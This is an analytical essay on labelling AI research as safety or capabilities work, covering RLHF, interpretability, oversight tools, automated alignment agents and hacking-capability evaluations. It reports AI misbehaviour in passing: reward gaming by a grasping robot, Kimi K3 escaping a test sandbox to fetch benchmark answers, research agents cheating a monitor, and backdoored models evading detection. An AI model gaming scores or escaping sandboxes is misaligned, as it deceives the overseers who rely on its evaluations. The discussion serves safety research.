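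Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 37 percent of cases, the cause was a problem that more careful reading or clearer writing might fix, such as a misread proposal or unfamiliarity with earlier work. But 23 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and another 21 percent came from different views on how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty. These two kinds resemble the disagreements Ngo describes, and a longer meeting is unlikely to settle them.

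AI models did worse than the researchers. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the label 60 percent of the time, and the lowest-scoring model did so about 41 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so most of the models were indistinguishable from guessing. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. General ability did not predict scores well. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents.

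The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers whose preferences became the labels had talked to a colleague first and the models had not. Baig and colleagues also report that Fable 5 reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Still, these results provide no evidence that a developer could rely on a language model to judge impact, as some projects have done to judge topic.

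*TASTE* tests only part of what an impact label requires. The researchers judged the quality of safety proposals, which bears on s, but not how far a proposal would speed up AI or how much harm that would do. Adding those questions would give judges more to disagree about. On the other hand, the proposals were all for similar kinds of safety research. Distinguishing a plan for AI control from a plan for cheaper training should be easier than choosing between two plans for AI control.

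A panel of judges helps most when each judge is already fairly accurate, which is when a panel is least needed. If there is a right answer and judges make independent mistakes, 77 percent agreement implies that each judge is right about 87 percent of the time and a majority of three about 95 percent. At 53 percent agreement, each judge is right about 62 percent of the time and a majority of three only 68 percent. Real panels will probably do worse, since people who work in the same field tend to make the same mistakes.

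When a label affects whether a project gets funding or permission, the funder or regulator should therefore ask several people for separate estimates of s and t, and should not rely on the applicants' own. Most of the benefits lie in the future, so a researcher who wants to believe that a project is good on balance can nearly always find an argument that it is. If the estimates of net benefit fall on both sides of zero, the accurate label is "undetermined". Judging by the evidence from *TASTE*, a large share of projects would get that label.

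## Classifying training methods that change both safety and usefulness

People have argued about RLHF for longer than about any other safety method, and its label under the impact criterion is still "undetermined". But the argument is useful to an assessor, who can see which facts were in dispute because both sides eventually quantified their claims.

### From a safety project to a standard technique

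In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code. A person compared pairs of short video clips, much as raters now compare a chatbot's answers, and the software requested more comparisons where its predictions were least certain. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. When the researchers instead spent two hours writing a goal by hand, the resulting backflip was less elegant.

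OpenAI presented the project as a step towards safe AI, since a slightly wrong goal can produce dangerous behaviour, and called it representative of its safety team's work. DeepMind (2017) also stressed that non-experts could teach such systems and that the method needed little feedback, both advantages for any product. The project had a capabilities externality from the start, because on some tasks human choices guided agents better than the task's own score did, and the agents trained on them performed better.

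OpenAI's researchers then applied the method to language models, completing a first project in 2019. A later study brought the method close to production quality. By 2022 the company's alignment team had used it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Analytics India Magazine described this as the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product.

The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The paper concludes that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. A manager who cared only about sales could have approved the project for that reason.

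ChatGPT followed in November 2022. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning leading language models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using it.

### Estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI

In early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF by arguing that researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. If nobody has built RLHF, few people will take seriously a warning that it will fail in some subtle way, especially while existing models have plenty of cruder faults. Later methods also build on RLHF, including debate, which also trains models on judgements that are expensive to collect. He thought other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered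 commercially, so his team had mainly made it available sooner and in a cleaner form.

He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He called both estimates wild guesses. They cover his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF.

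A commenter on the defence found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success. The commenter thought that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. They estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities and credited most of that to RLHF.

Christiano at first thought the figure unreasonable. He replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a free chat assistant that anyone could try, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. But the commenter was counting all spending on AI in 2023, which they put at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. They then expressed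 their views in terms of time.

| What sped up AI | Whose estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | The commenter | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT, at half the total | Calculated from the commenter's figures | 4 to 8 weeks |

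The first and last rows describe different labelling units. One is a person's work over four years, and the other is a technique's contribution to a product that a different team built. The two sources' estimates for the release of ChatGPT are much closer than "a few days" and "$10 billion" suggest, but the gap still matters for the label. If each day of speed-up adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, as in the earlier worked example, RLHF had to remove about 0.03 points to justify three days, but 0.28 to 0.56 points to justify four to eight weeks.

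### The facts in dispute

Much of the gap depends on what OpenAI could have done without RLHF. The obvious alternative was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good example conversations. Christiano thought this would have had a very similar effect. The commenter thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over what a chatbot wouldn't say, and that the lack of such control had been the main problem with earlier chatbots.

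In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards users, which the commenter took as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was another reader's guess, and Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The Bing chatbot could also search the web, which gave people an extra way to manipulate it. The two products differed in so many ways that comparing them provides little evidence about RLHF.

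They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. The commenter pointed out that Anthropic was the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the team that built ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have used RLHF or something equally good without his earlier research. The commenter objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if convinced that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Google and Meta had adopted RLHF by mid-2023, but by then ChatGPT's success had demonstrated the method's commercial value, so we can't infer from their choice what they would have done otherwise.

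People can agree on the amount of extra investment and still disagree about how much it speeds up AGI. The commenter thought the extra money would go more directly to building AGI than most AI spending does, and so would speed it up three to five times as much per dollar. The commenter also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. But Christiano thought that slowing investment would partly backfire, because spending would later grow faster from a lower starting level.

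Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and related methods to start working on fairly small language models, and had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the research that was supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well even on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on something else while other people developed RLHF. He considered this the best argument that his work had made little difference. Unlike the commenter's argument, which raises the estimate of the harm, this one lowers the estimate of the safety benefit.

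Anthropic also counted RLHF as safety research, partly because it makes models more valuable. The commenter saw that added value as the harm, so Anthropic's reason holds only if developers spend enough of the proceeds on safety work they would not otherwise have paid for.

An assessor who can't settle these disputes should record the 2017 research as undetermined under the impact criterion. It is clearly safety research by topic, since it was about teaching machines human goals, and by intent, since a safety team did it for a stated safety reason.

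### The same technique at different dates

An assessor can't decide from this how to label RLHF today. Christiano himself warned that improving or studying RLHF isn't automatically alignment work, and said researchers should explain how a project addresses an important failure. He was interested, for instance, in failures too rare to appear in ordinary training and tasks where people can't easily judge whether an answer is right.

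Casper and colleagues describe several failures that would qualify. Human raters reward answers that look good to them, so RLHF can teach a model to sound confident when it is wrong or to agree with whatever the user believes. In one experiment they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. A project to help raters find those errors would have a strong claim to the safety label, while a project that used RLHF to make a chatbot's tone more pleasant would have almost no claim to it.

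The first RLHF study and a company's hundredth product run are different labelling units, even if they share most of their code. The 2017 study tested whether people could train a system this way, while the hundredth run applies a known method to a new model. The resulting chatbot would be worse without that training, and perhaps dangerous, but nobody learns anything new about making AI safe. The company also couldn't sell the chatbot without some training of this kind, so the project would have gone ahead without a safety reason.

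An assessor could apply the same rule every year, counting RLHF work as safety research only if it tests something unknown about preventing harm. The 2017 study would qualify, as would a new study of how models mislead their raters, but the hundredth RLHF run would not. InstructGPT is harder to label because it was both a research result and a product. Its alignment team could cite a safety aim and its customers got a more useful model, so its intent is mixed.

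Labels based on the stage of training go out of date faster. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after its long first stage of general training. For InstructGPT, it was a small addition aimed largely at behaviour. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The Kimi release post describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task and reports gains in all of them. A company that classified all post-training as safety work would have slightly overstated its safety share in 2022, but in 2026 it would be counting one of the main ways to make models more capable as safety work.

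### Reducing false statements

Kimi K3.1 Pro also makes fewer false claims than Kimi K3. On Moonshot's own test, the share of false claims reportedly fell from 23.4 to 8.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The test uses deliberately difficult questions, so these are not everyday error rates, but a fall of almost two thirds is large.

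To label the improvement, an assessor needs to know how Moonshot achieved it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly. One team gives it more knowledge, and it gets 850 right and 150 wrong. Another team teaches it to recognise when it doesn't know. It still gets 700 right, but it declines to answer 200 of the questions it used to get wrong, which leaves 100 false answers. The first team cut the share of false answers from 30 to 15 percent by making the model more capable. The second cut it to 12.5 percent of the answers given without adding to what the model knows.

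Both teams' work would probably count as safety research under a topic list that includes truthfulness. Under the impact criterion, the first team's work looks like capabilities research and the second team's like safety research. K3.1 Pro received much more general training than K3, so its lower error rate could come from that training, from the method meant to reduce false claims, or from both. A fair test would compare two versions of K3.1 Pro that differ only in that method, and would count correct answers and refusals separately.

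Christiano argues that making AI systems more honest has externalities. In his view, confident falsehoods are a major obstacle to selling them, so a method that removes these falsehoods makes AI more valuable and may bring in investment. A critic replied that commercial value is different from general capability and has a much smaller effect on progress. This distinction fits the narrow definition of capabilities research, but the impact criterion has to count any speed-up, including one that comes through sales. The second team's work is therefore only probably safety research.

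### Reducing reward gaming

A system games its reward when it gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In an example OpenAI found in 2017, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers added lines to the picture to help people judge depth. This stopped the deception and made the training signal for grasping more accurate, so the fix served both safety and capabilities.

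Modern models have more ways to do this. Constantin describes how in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine it, to look up a benchmark's answers online. Preventing such behaviour has a safety purpose, because a model that breaks out of a test to raise its score might also ignore restrictions in real work. Companies also have a commercial reason to prevent it, since a customer who asks for working software doesn't want a program that only passes the tests.

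Gaming also distorts capability measurements. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 programming tests, 10 of them by cheating. After a new training method, it passes 54 and never cheats. Its score has fallen by 6 points, although its genuine passes have risen from 50 to 54. Someone who used the raw scores would conclude that the method had made the model safer but less capable, when it had improved both safety and capability. Assessors should count passes obtained by cheating as failures before comparing scores. Similarly, when Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with its competitors on a test of financial analysis, it gave zero to competitors' runs that had looked up the reference answers online (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

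The choice of fix also affects the label. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* suggests that process supervision, which gives a model feedback on its steps rather than only on its final answer, might reduce reward hacking. It notes that most research on the method has used mathematics problems. If a study of process supervision reports only that more answers were correct, it shows a gain in capability but not whether the method affects reward hacking.

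### The alignment tax

Developers often ask how much a safety method lowers a model's general performance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls this loss the alignment tax and presents RLHF as a method with a low tax, which companies are more likely to adopt. The change in general test scores can measure both the alignment tax and the capabilities externality. A method that lowers scores by 2 points has a tax of 2, and one that raises them by 5 has an externality of 5.

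Someone who wants every developer to adopt a training method will prefer one that raises scores, while someone who worries about speeding up AI will prefer one that does not. An assessor has to consider the effects on both adoption and the speed of AI progress.

A method that barely changes general capabilities is easier to label. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data to give it better tendencies before post-training begins. The method improved alignment and appeared to affect general capabilities only marginally. It also needs no new algorithm, so developers could adopt it easily. This is a much clearer case of safety research than RLHF was, because its alignment tax and capabilities externality are both too small to argue over.

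### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot used a different kind of method to make K3.1 Pro worse at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had become steadily better at this as the company increased post-training. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

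It then tested models trained with and without the removed data. In each task, the model gets the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To pass, it must get the software to run code of the attacker's choice within three attempts. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version 81 percent.

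Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model still succeeds 81 percent of the time. The previous model, K3, succeeded only 33.3 percent of the time, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability, perhaps because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill.

Moonshot had a particular reason to change the training data, because it was about to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. A developer that has released its weights can no longer easily restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains. K3's safeguards had also been weak. British and American government institutes found that they didn't block work on exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.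 Teaching a model a skill it never learned is harder than recovering one it was only trained to withhold, although someone with suitable data could still do it.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is more credible than most stated safety aims, because the company gave up a skill that some customers would have paid for. It may also have wanted to avoid regulation, which is a different motive from avoiding harm. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier, probably too late to prompt Moonshot to remove the skill, though the company could have expected something of the kind.

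Under the impact criterion, the removal and the release of the model need separate labels. Compared with releasing the model with its full hacking ability, the removal reduced risk and is unlikely to have sped up AI. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the same tasks, so the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above an existing open model to just below it. The benefit is probably small, since attackers could already use DeepSeek's model.

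Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Data that helps a model attack software can also help it find flaws to repair, so removing the data will have made the model less useful to defenders too. The case for calling the removal safety research depends on it having hindered attackers more than defenders, which the test doesn't measure. An assessor would also want to compare the model's ordinary programming ability with and without the data.

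The release as a whole is capabilities work because it made a stronger general model widely available, though one part of the work reduced the harm. A company that counted the entire training run as safety research because it had removed some dangerous data would make the same mistake as one that counted a whole chatbot as safety research because it had used RLHF.

The following verdicts use a topic list that includes misuse and truthfulness, and judge intent by the immediate aim of whoever approved the work.

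| Labelling unit | Topic | Intent | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RLHF study, 2017 | Safety | Safety | Undetermined |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Safety | Mixed | Undetermined |
| Hundredth RLHF run for a product | Safety if the list names RLHF | Not safety | Neither safety nor capabilities research |
| Fewer false statements through more knowledge | Safety | Usually not safety | Capabilities |
| Fewer false statements through admitting ignorance | Safety | Mixed | Probably safety |
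| Less reward gaming | Safety | Mixed | Probably safety, if the gain remains after rescoring |
| Adding synthetic alignment data to training | Safety | Safety | Probably safety |
| Moonshot's removal of hacking data | Safety | Probably safety | Probably safety, with a small effect |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as a whole | Not safety | Not safety | Capabilities |

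## Classifying interpretability, oversight tools and automated safety research

Interpretability, scalable oversight and automated safety research mainly produce knowledge or tools, so their effects depend on how other people use them. Comparing models trained with and without a method therefore reveals much less about these effects. Most topic lists count all three as safety research, but they can also help developers build stronger models.

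### How understanding a model helps both sides

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of computation. Interpretability research has produced safety tools such as probes, small classifiers that use these activations to try to detect, for example, when the model is making a false statement. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, describes such lie detectors as reasonably accurate, though they struggle with sophisticated deception and with models trained to evade them. In 2024, Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when models with a hidden trigger were about to behave dangerously, even though the models had appeared safe in training. Researchers can also steer a model by altering its activations while it runs, to make its answers more truthful or less toxic.

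The same knowledge can help people design models. Once researchers know which computation gives a model a useful skill, they can build that computation into a more efficient design or reward it during training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes early successes in using a model's attention patterns to set rewards in reinforcement learning, and recommends using more such findings to improve algorithms.

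### From induction heads to commercial models

The best-documented case of interpretability research contributing to capabilities began with Anthropic's 2022 study of induction heads. An induction head is a part of a model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. If a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and "Captain" appears again ten pages later, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor". The study argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

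*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a test for state space models, which carry a running summary of the text. A transformer's attention instead compares every word with every earlier word, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. In the test, a model reads a string of symbols and must recall which one followed a special marker. Two existing state space designs got 35.6 and 6.8 percent right, while attention got 100 percent. Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could neither remember what followed an event nor compare distant symbols. They built a layer called H3 that could do both, and it also scored 100 percent.

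They then trained small models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A transformer of the same size scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (older design) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3 beat the older design by 3 points without attention layers but by only 0.2 points with two of them, presumably because the attention layers already handled the recall. The smaller lead matters for the label because later commercial models also combine the two kinds of layer.

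A year later, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) used induction heads as one of two tasks to motivate a better state space design. The resulting model generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. NVIDIA then adopted a successor, Mamba-2, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models that use it in most places where a transformer would use attention. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a model with 550 billion parameters that runs five times as fast as other leading open models at about the same accuracy. NVIDIA was still using the design in October 2026 (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

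A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about H3, argued that no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, and that structure people build into networks by hand rarely survives scaling. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but it no longer holds, at least for open models.

Interpretability still deserves less credit than this chain of papers suggests. Fu and colleagues took their other recall test from earlier work, and Gu and Dao's other task was a variant of an old copying test. Nemotron's speed also depends on several unrelated techniques. If someone would otherwise have found the same weakness in state space models six months later, the induction-head study brought one more efficient design forward by six months, which is a much smaller effect than bringing all AI progress forward by six months.

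### Arguments about publishing

Another commenter under the same post thinks public interpretability research does more harm than good. The commenter argues that anyone can use the findings for capabilities or alignment, but capabilities researchers will use them most because their work is easier and far more people do it. The commenter recommends focusing on models' values, since the results would have few other applications, and sharing the riskiest findings only with trusted alignment researchers.

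One respondent objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, because one more way to improve capabilities may add nothing if there are already many, whereas one workable approach to alignment could be very valuable. This is a good objection, but it helps only if interpretability eventually supplies such an approach. Others in the discussion defend publication because secrecy would damage a young academic field, and because a capabilities researcher who switches to interpretability is probably a gain for safety.

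A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* would hold back a finding given a strong, specific reason to expect it to advance capabilities, but sees no need for special caution about interpretability in general. That rule is workable for most papers, but it would probably not have stopped the induction-head study, because few people reading a paper about how transformers copy words would have foreseen it contributing to a rival architecture. The decision to publish is also separate from the decision to label a paper as safety research, since safety research can still be unwise to release.

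### What researchers now expect from interpretability

How much interpretability benefits safety is also in dispute. Neel Nanda, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, leads Google DeepMind's team in the field. Introducing a 2025 interview with him, Robert Wiblin reported that the most ambitious version of the project was "probably dead", because Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes his team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on particular safety problems with measurable test tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. In that work, simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

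*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a method judged this way has to beat simpler methods that never look inside the model. It argues that research then survives if it improves the metric, whether or not anyone understands more. The matter was still open in November 2026. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They said it was unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. The risks they list include false confidence and attackers exploiting what researchers learn.

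The pragmatic approach makes projects easier to assess because each has a stated problem and a measure of success. Under the impact criterion, a probe for deception is probably safety research, unless evidence shows that it catches nothing that ordinary tests miss. A general study of how language models compute cannot be labelled yet. It would count as capabilities research if someone showed that it had made a stronger or cheaper design possible much sooner, and as safety research if a developer had found and fixed a dangerous flaw because of it. Work on models that are interpretable by design is easier to label, since *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that such models typically perform worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. This is an alignment tax, so few people would build them for performance.

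In all these cases, the label should go to the individual project. Interpretability is too broad to label as a whole, although it is the largest subject in the 2026 count of safety papers and Ngo's grid places all of it in the row furthest from engineering.

### Oversight tools and training data

A tool that finds errors in AI output can protect users or improve the next model. Suppose a company has 10,000 sample answers for training a coding assistant, and 1,000 contain bugs that reviewers missed. The company builds a critic, a model that looks for mistakes, and it finds 600 of the faulty answers. If engineers repair those answers, the error rate in the training data falls from 10 to 4 percent and the next assistant learns to write better code. If they run the same critic on the assistant's finished work, it can stop a bug, or deliberate sabotage, from reaching a customer. The same critic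 can also help raters score answers more accurately, which improves the reward in RLHF.

A 2026 experiment on weak supervision shows how closely the two uses are connected. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

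PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70 has a PGR of 0.5. Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, which proposed methods and tested them in parallel. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that after 800 hours of combined work the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat data, equivalent to a score of 79.4 in the example. This was well above a baseline that people had tuned. The effort cost about $18,000.

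The experiment made no model more capable than ordinary training could have, because the researchers had the correct labels and could have trained on them. The capabilities externality would come later, on tasks where nobody has correct labels or where they are too expensive. A method with a high PGR would let developers get performance from a strong model that they could not otherwise get on these tasks, which are also the ones safety researchers want the method for.

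Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, expects companies to put a lot of effort into overcoming the difficulties in evaluating AI work, because these also hold back automated capabilities research and much commercial automation. He finds this somewhat reassuring, but it weakens the case for labelling work on them as safety research, since a safety benefit that industry would have paid for anyway adds little to s in the net-benefit formula. Carlsmith also cautions that errors may matter less in other fields, that the solutions may arrive too late, and that some alignment research is conceptual and can't be checked by experiment or proof. The case for labelling oversight of conceptual work as safety research is therefore stronger, although a commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* expects market pressure to improve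 AI's conceptual work too, because ordinary science needs it.

Under the impact criterion, the label for a general-purpose critic depends on whether developers use it mainly to block bad output or to raise general performance. Part of this is easy to test by comparing the general scores of models trained on the checked and the unchecked data. The research project that produced the critic can keep a label based on its own aim. Each later computing job needs its own label, so the company in the example should count the hours spent checking for sabotage as safety work and the hours spent repairing general coding data as capabilities work.

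### The August 2026 study of automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do a whole cycle of safety research. They chose ten failures that benchmarks can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each failure, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that showed it clearly.

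Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it and posted the result for the other agents to read.

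A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which stops a method from winning on one benchmark alone. A method that closes 81 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 1 percent on another has an ordinary average of 41 percent but a geometric mean of 9 percent.

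The share of the gap closed by the best method ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that the agents closed 85 percent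 of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

The study gives little sign of a capabilities externality in the methods themselves. The capability check covered general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and disqualified only methods that did clearly worse. A longer version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, and that five of them lost 9.5 to 12 points, a drop the check could miss. These methods therefore seem to carry an alignment tax.

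There are also reasons to doubt that better scores mean lower risk. The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at the organisation Arcadia Impact. It reports that people who read the agents' long logs often formed wrong impressions, and that agents pursued metrics in ways that missed the point of the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. For those failures, the methods the agents found are probably safety research under all three criteria.

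### Whether building the agents is safety work

The agents are harder to label than the methods they found. An agent that reads papers, proposes a training method and keeps whatever raises the score can raise a mathematics score as easily as an honesty score, perhaps more easily. Carlsmith calls this type of work "number-go-up" and notes that capabilities research has a lot of it. Chen and colleagues say that some failures in future systems may appear only over days of work, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

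Much of the software around the agents is not specific to safety. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. In a separate comparison, removing the literature survey cut it from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, a capabilities team would want both parts. The benchmarks for deception and jailbreaks are specific to safety. Anthropic has released the whole system for others to build on.

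The best argument for the safety label is that capabilities research will be automated whatever safety researchers do. Carlsmith warns that if AI speeds up capabilities work while safety work still depends on slow and scarce people, they will probably run out of time. The August study started from a commercial model that could already write code and run experiments, so the added software may have given capabilities teams little they lacked. In that case t is small and the system could reduce risk on balance. This argument doesn't cover making the underlying model a better researcher in general, which is capabilities research even if a safety team asks for it, for the same reason that training GPT-3 was.

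We could label the agent system if we knew whether capabilities teams already had something as good and how developers divide the agents' time. Suppose a safety team builds such a system and its company runs it for 10,000 hours, with 1,000 going to reducing deception and 9,000 to raising general performance. The company would report 10,000 hours of safety work if the label applied to the tool, but only 1,000 if it applied to each run. The second figure better describes what the company did.

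### Later use as a ground for relabelling

After H3 and Mamba drew on the induction-head study, an assessor might want to remove its safety label. Later events can change the verdict on the study's impact, but not the verdicts on topic and intent, because they don't alter the paper's subject or the reasons for writing it. In early 2023, an assessor would have found one experimental layer in small models, while an assessor today finds a product line that includes models with hundreds of billions of parameters. An impact verdict therefore needs a date, and any revision should appear beside the earlier verdict so that readers can see what changed.

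Relabelling would also have to work in both directions. If use by a capabilities team can remove the safety label, use by a safety team can confer it. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on open models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and others, and nobody would conclude that training those models had been safety research. It is more accurate to leave the original project's label alone, unless the new evidence changes its own estimated impact, and to give the later use a label of its own. These are the verdicts as of December 2026, with intent judged by the immediate aim:

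| Original work | Topic | Intent | Impact | Later use, labelled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction-head study, 2022 | Safety | Probably safety | Undetermined | H3 and Mamba: capabilities |
| Probe for deception | Safety | Safety | Probably safety | Similar findings used to improve reasoning: capabilities |
| Weak-to-strong training study | Safety | Safety | Undetermined | Training a general model where correct labels are missing: capabilities |
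| Methods found in the August study | Safety | Safety | Probably safety | Routine use in a product: neither |
| The agent system | Depends on whether the list covers research tools | Safety | Undetermined | Raising mathematics scores: capabilities |

How much an unexpected use of a result should matter depends on what the label was for. A funder has no reason to demand its money back because other people found another use for a result, and researchers who feared this would have an incentive to keep quiet about such uses. But the funder should expect more speed-up from the next proposal of the same kind. A regulator's permission should depend on how people use the tool now, because that is where the risk comes from. For example, permission to run research agents on deception benchmarks should lapse when somebody replaces those benchmarks with tests of general ability, even if the agents' code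 has not changed.

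## Classifying dangerous-capability evaluation and elicitation

To find out how much harm a model could do, evaluators often have to make it better at the capability they are worried about. The improved model, the software around it and the test may also be useful to people who build products.

### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators begin with a harm and somebody who might cause it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the question as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish, or in some cases what it can accomplish itself. If the worry is that a model could help a small criminal group break into company networks, the evaluators work out which steps the group can't manage unaided, build tasks that require those steps, and try to get the model's best performance on them. The developer compares the result with a threshold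 and decides on safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development.

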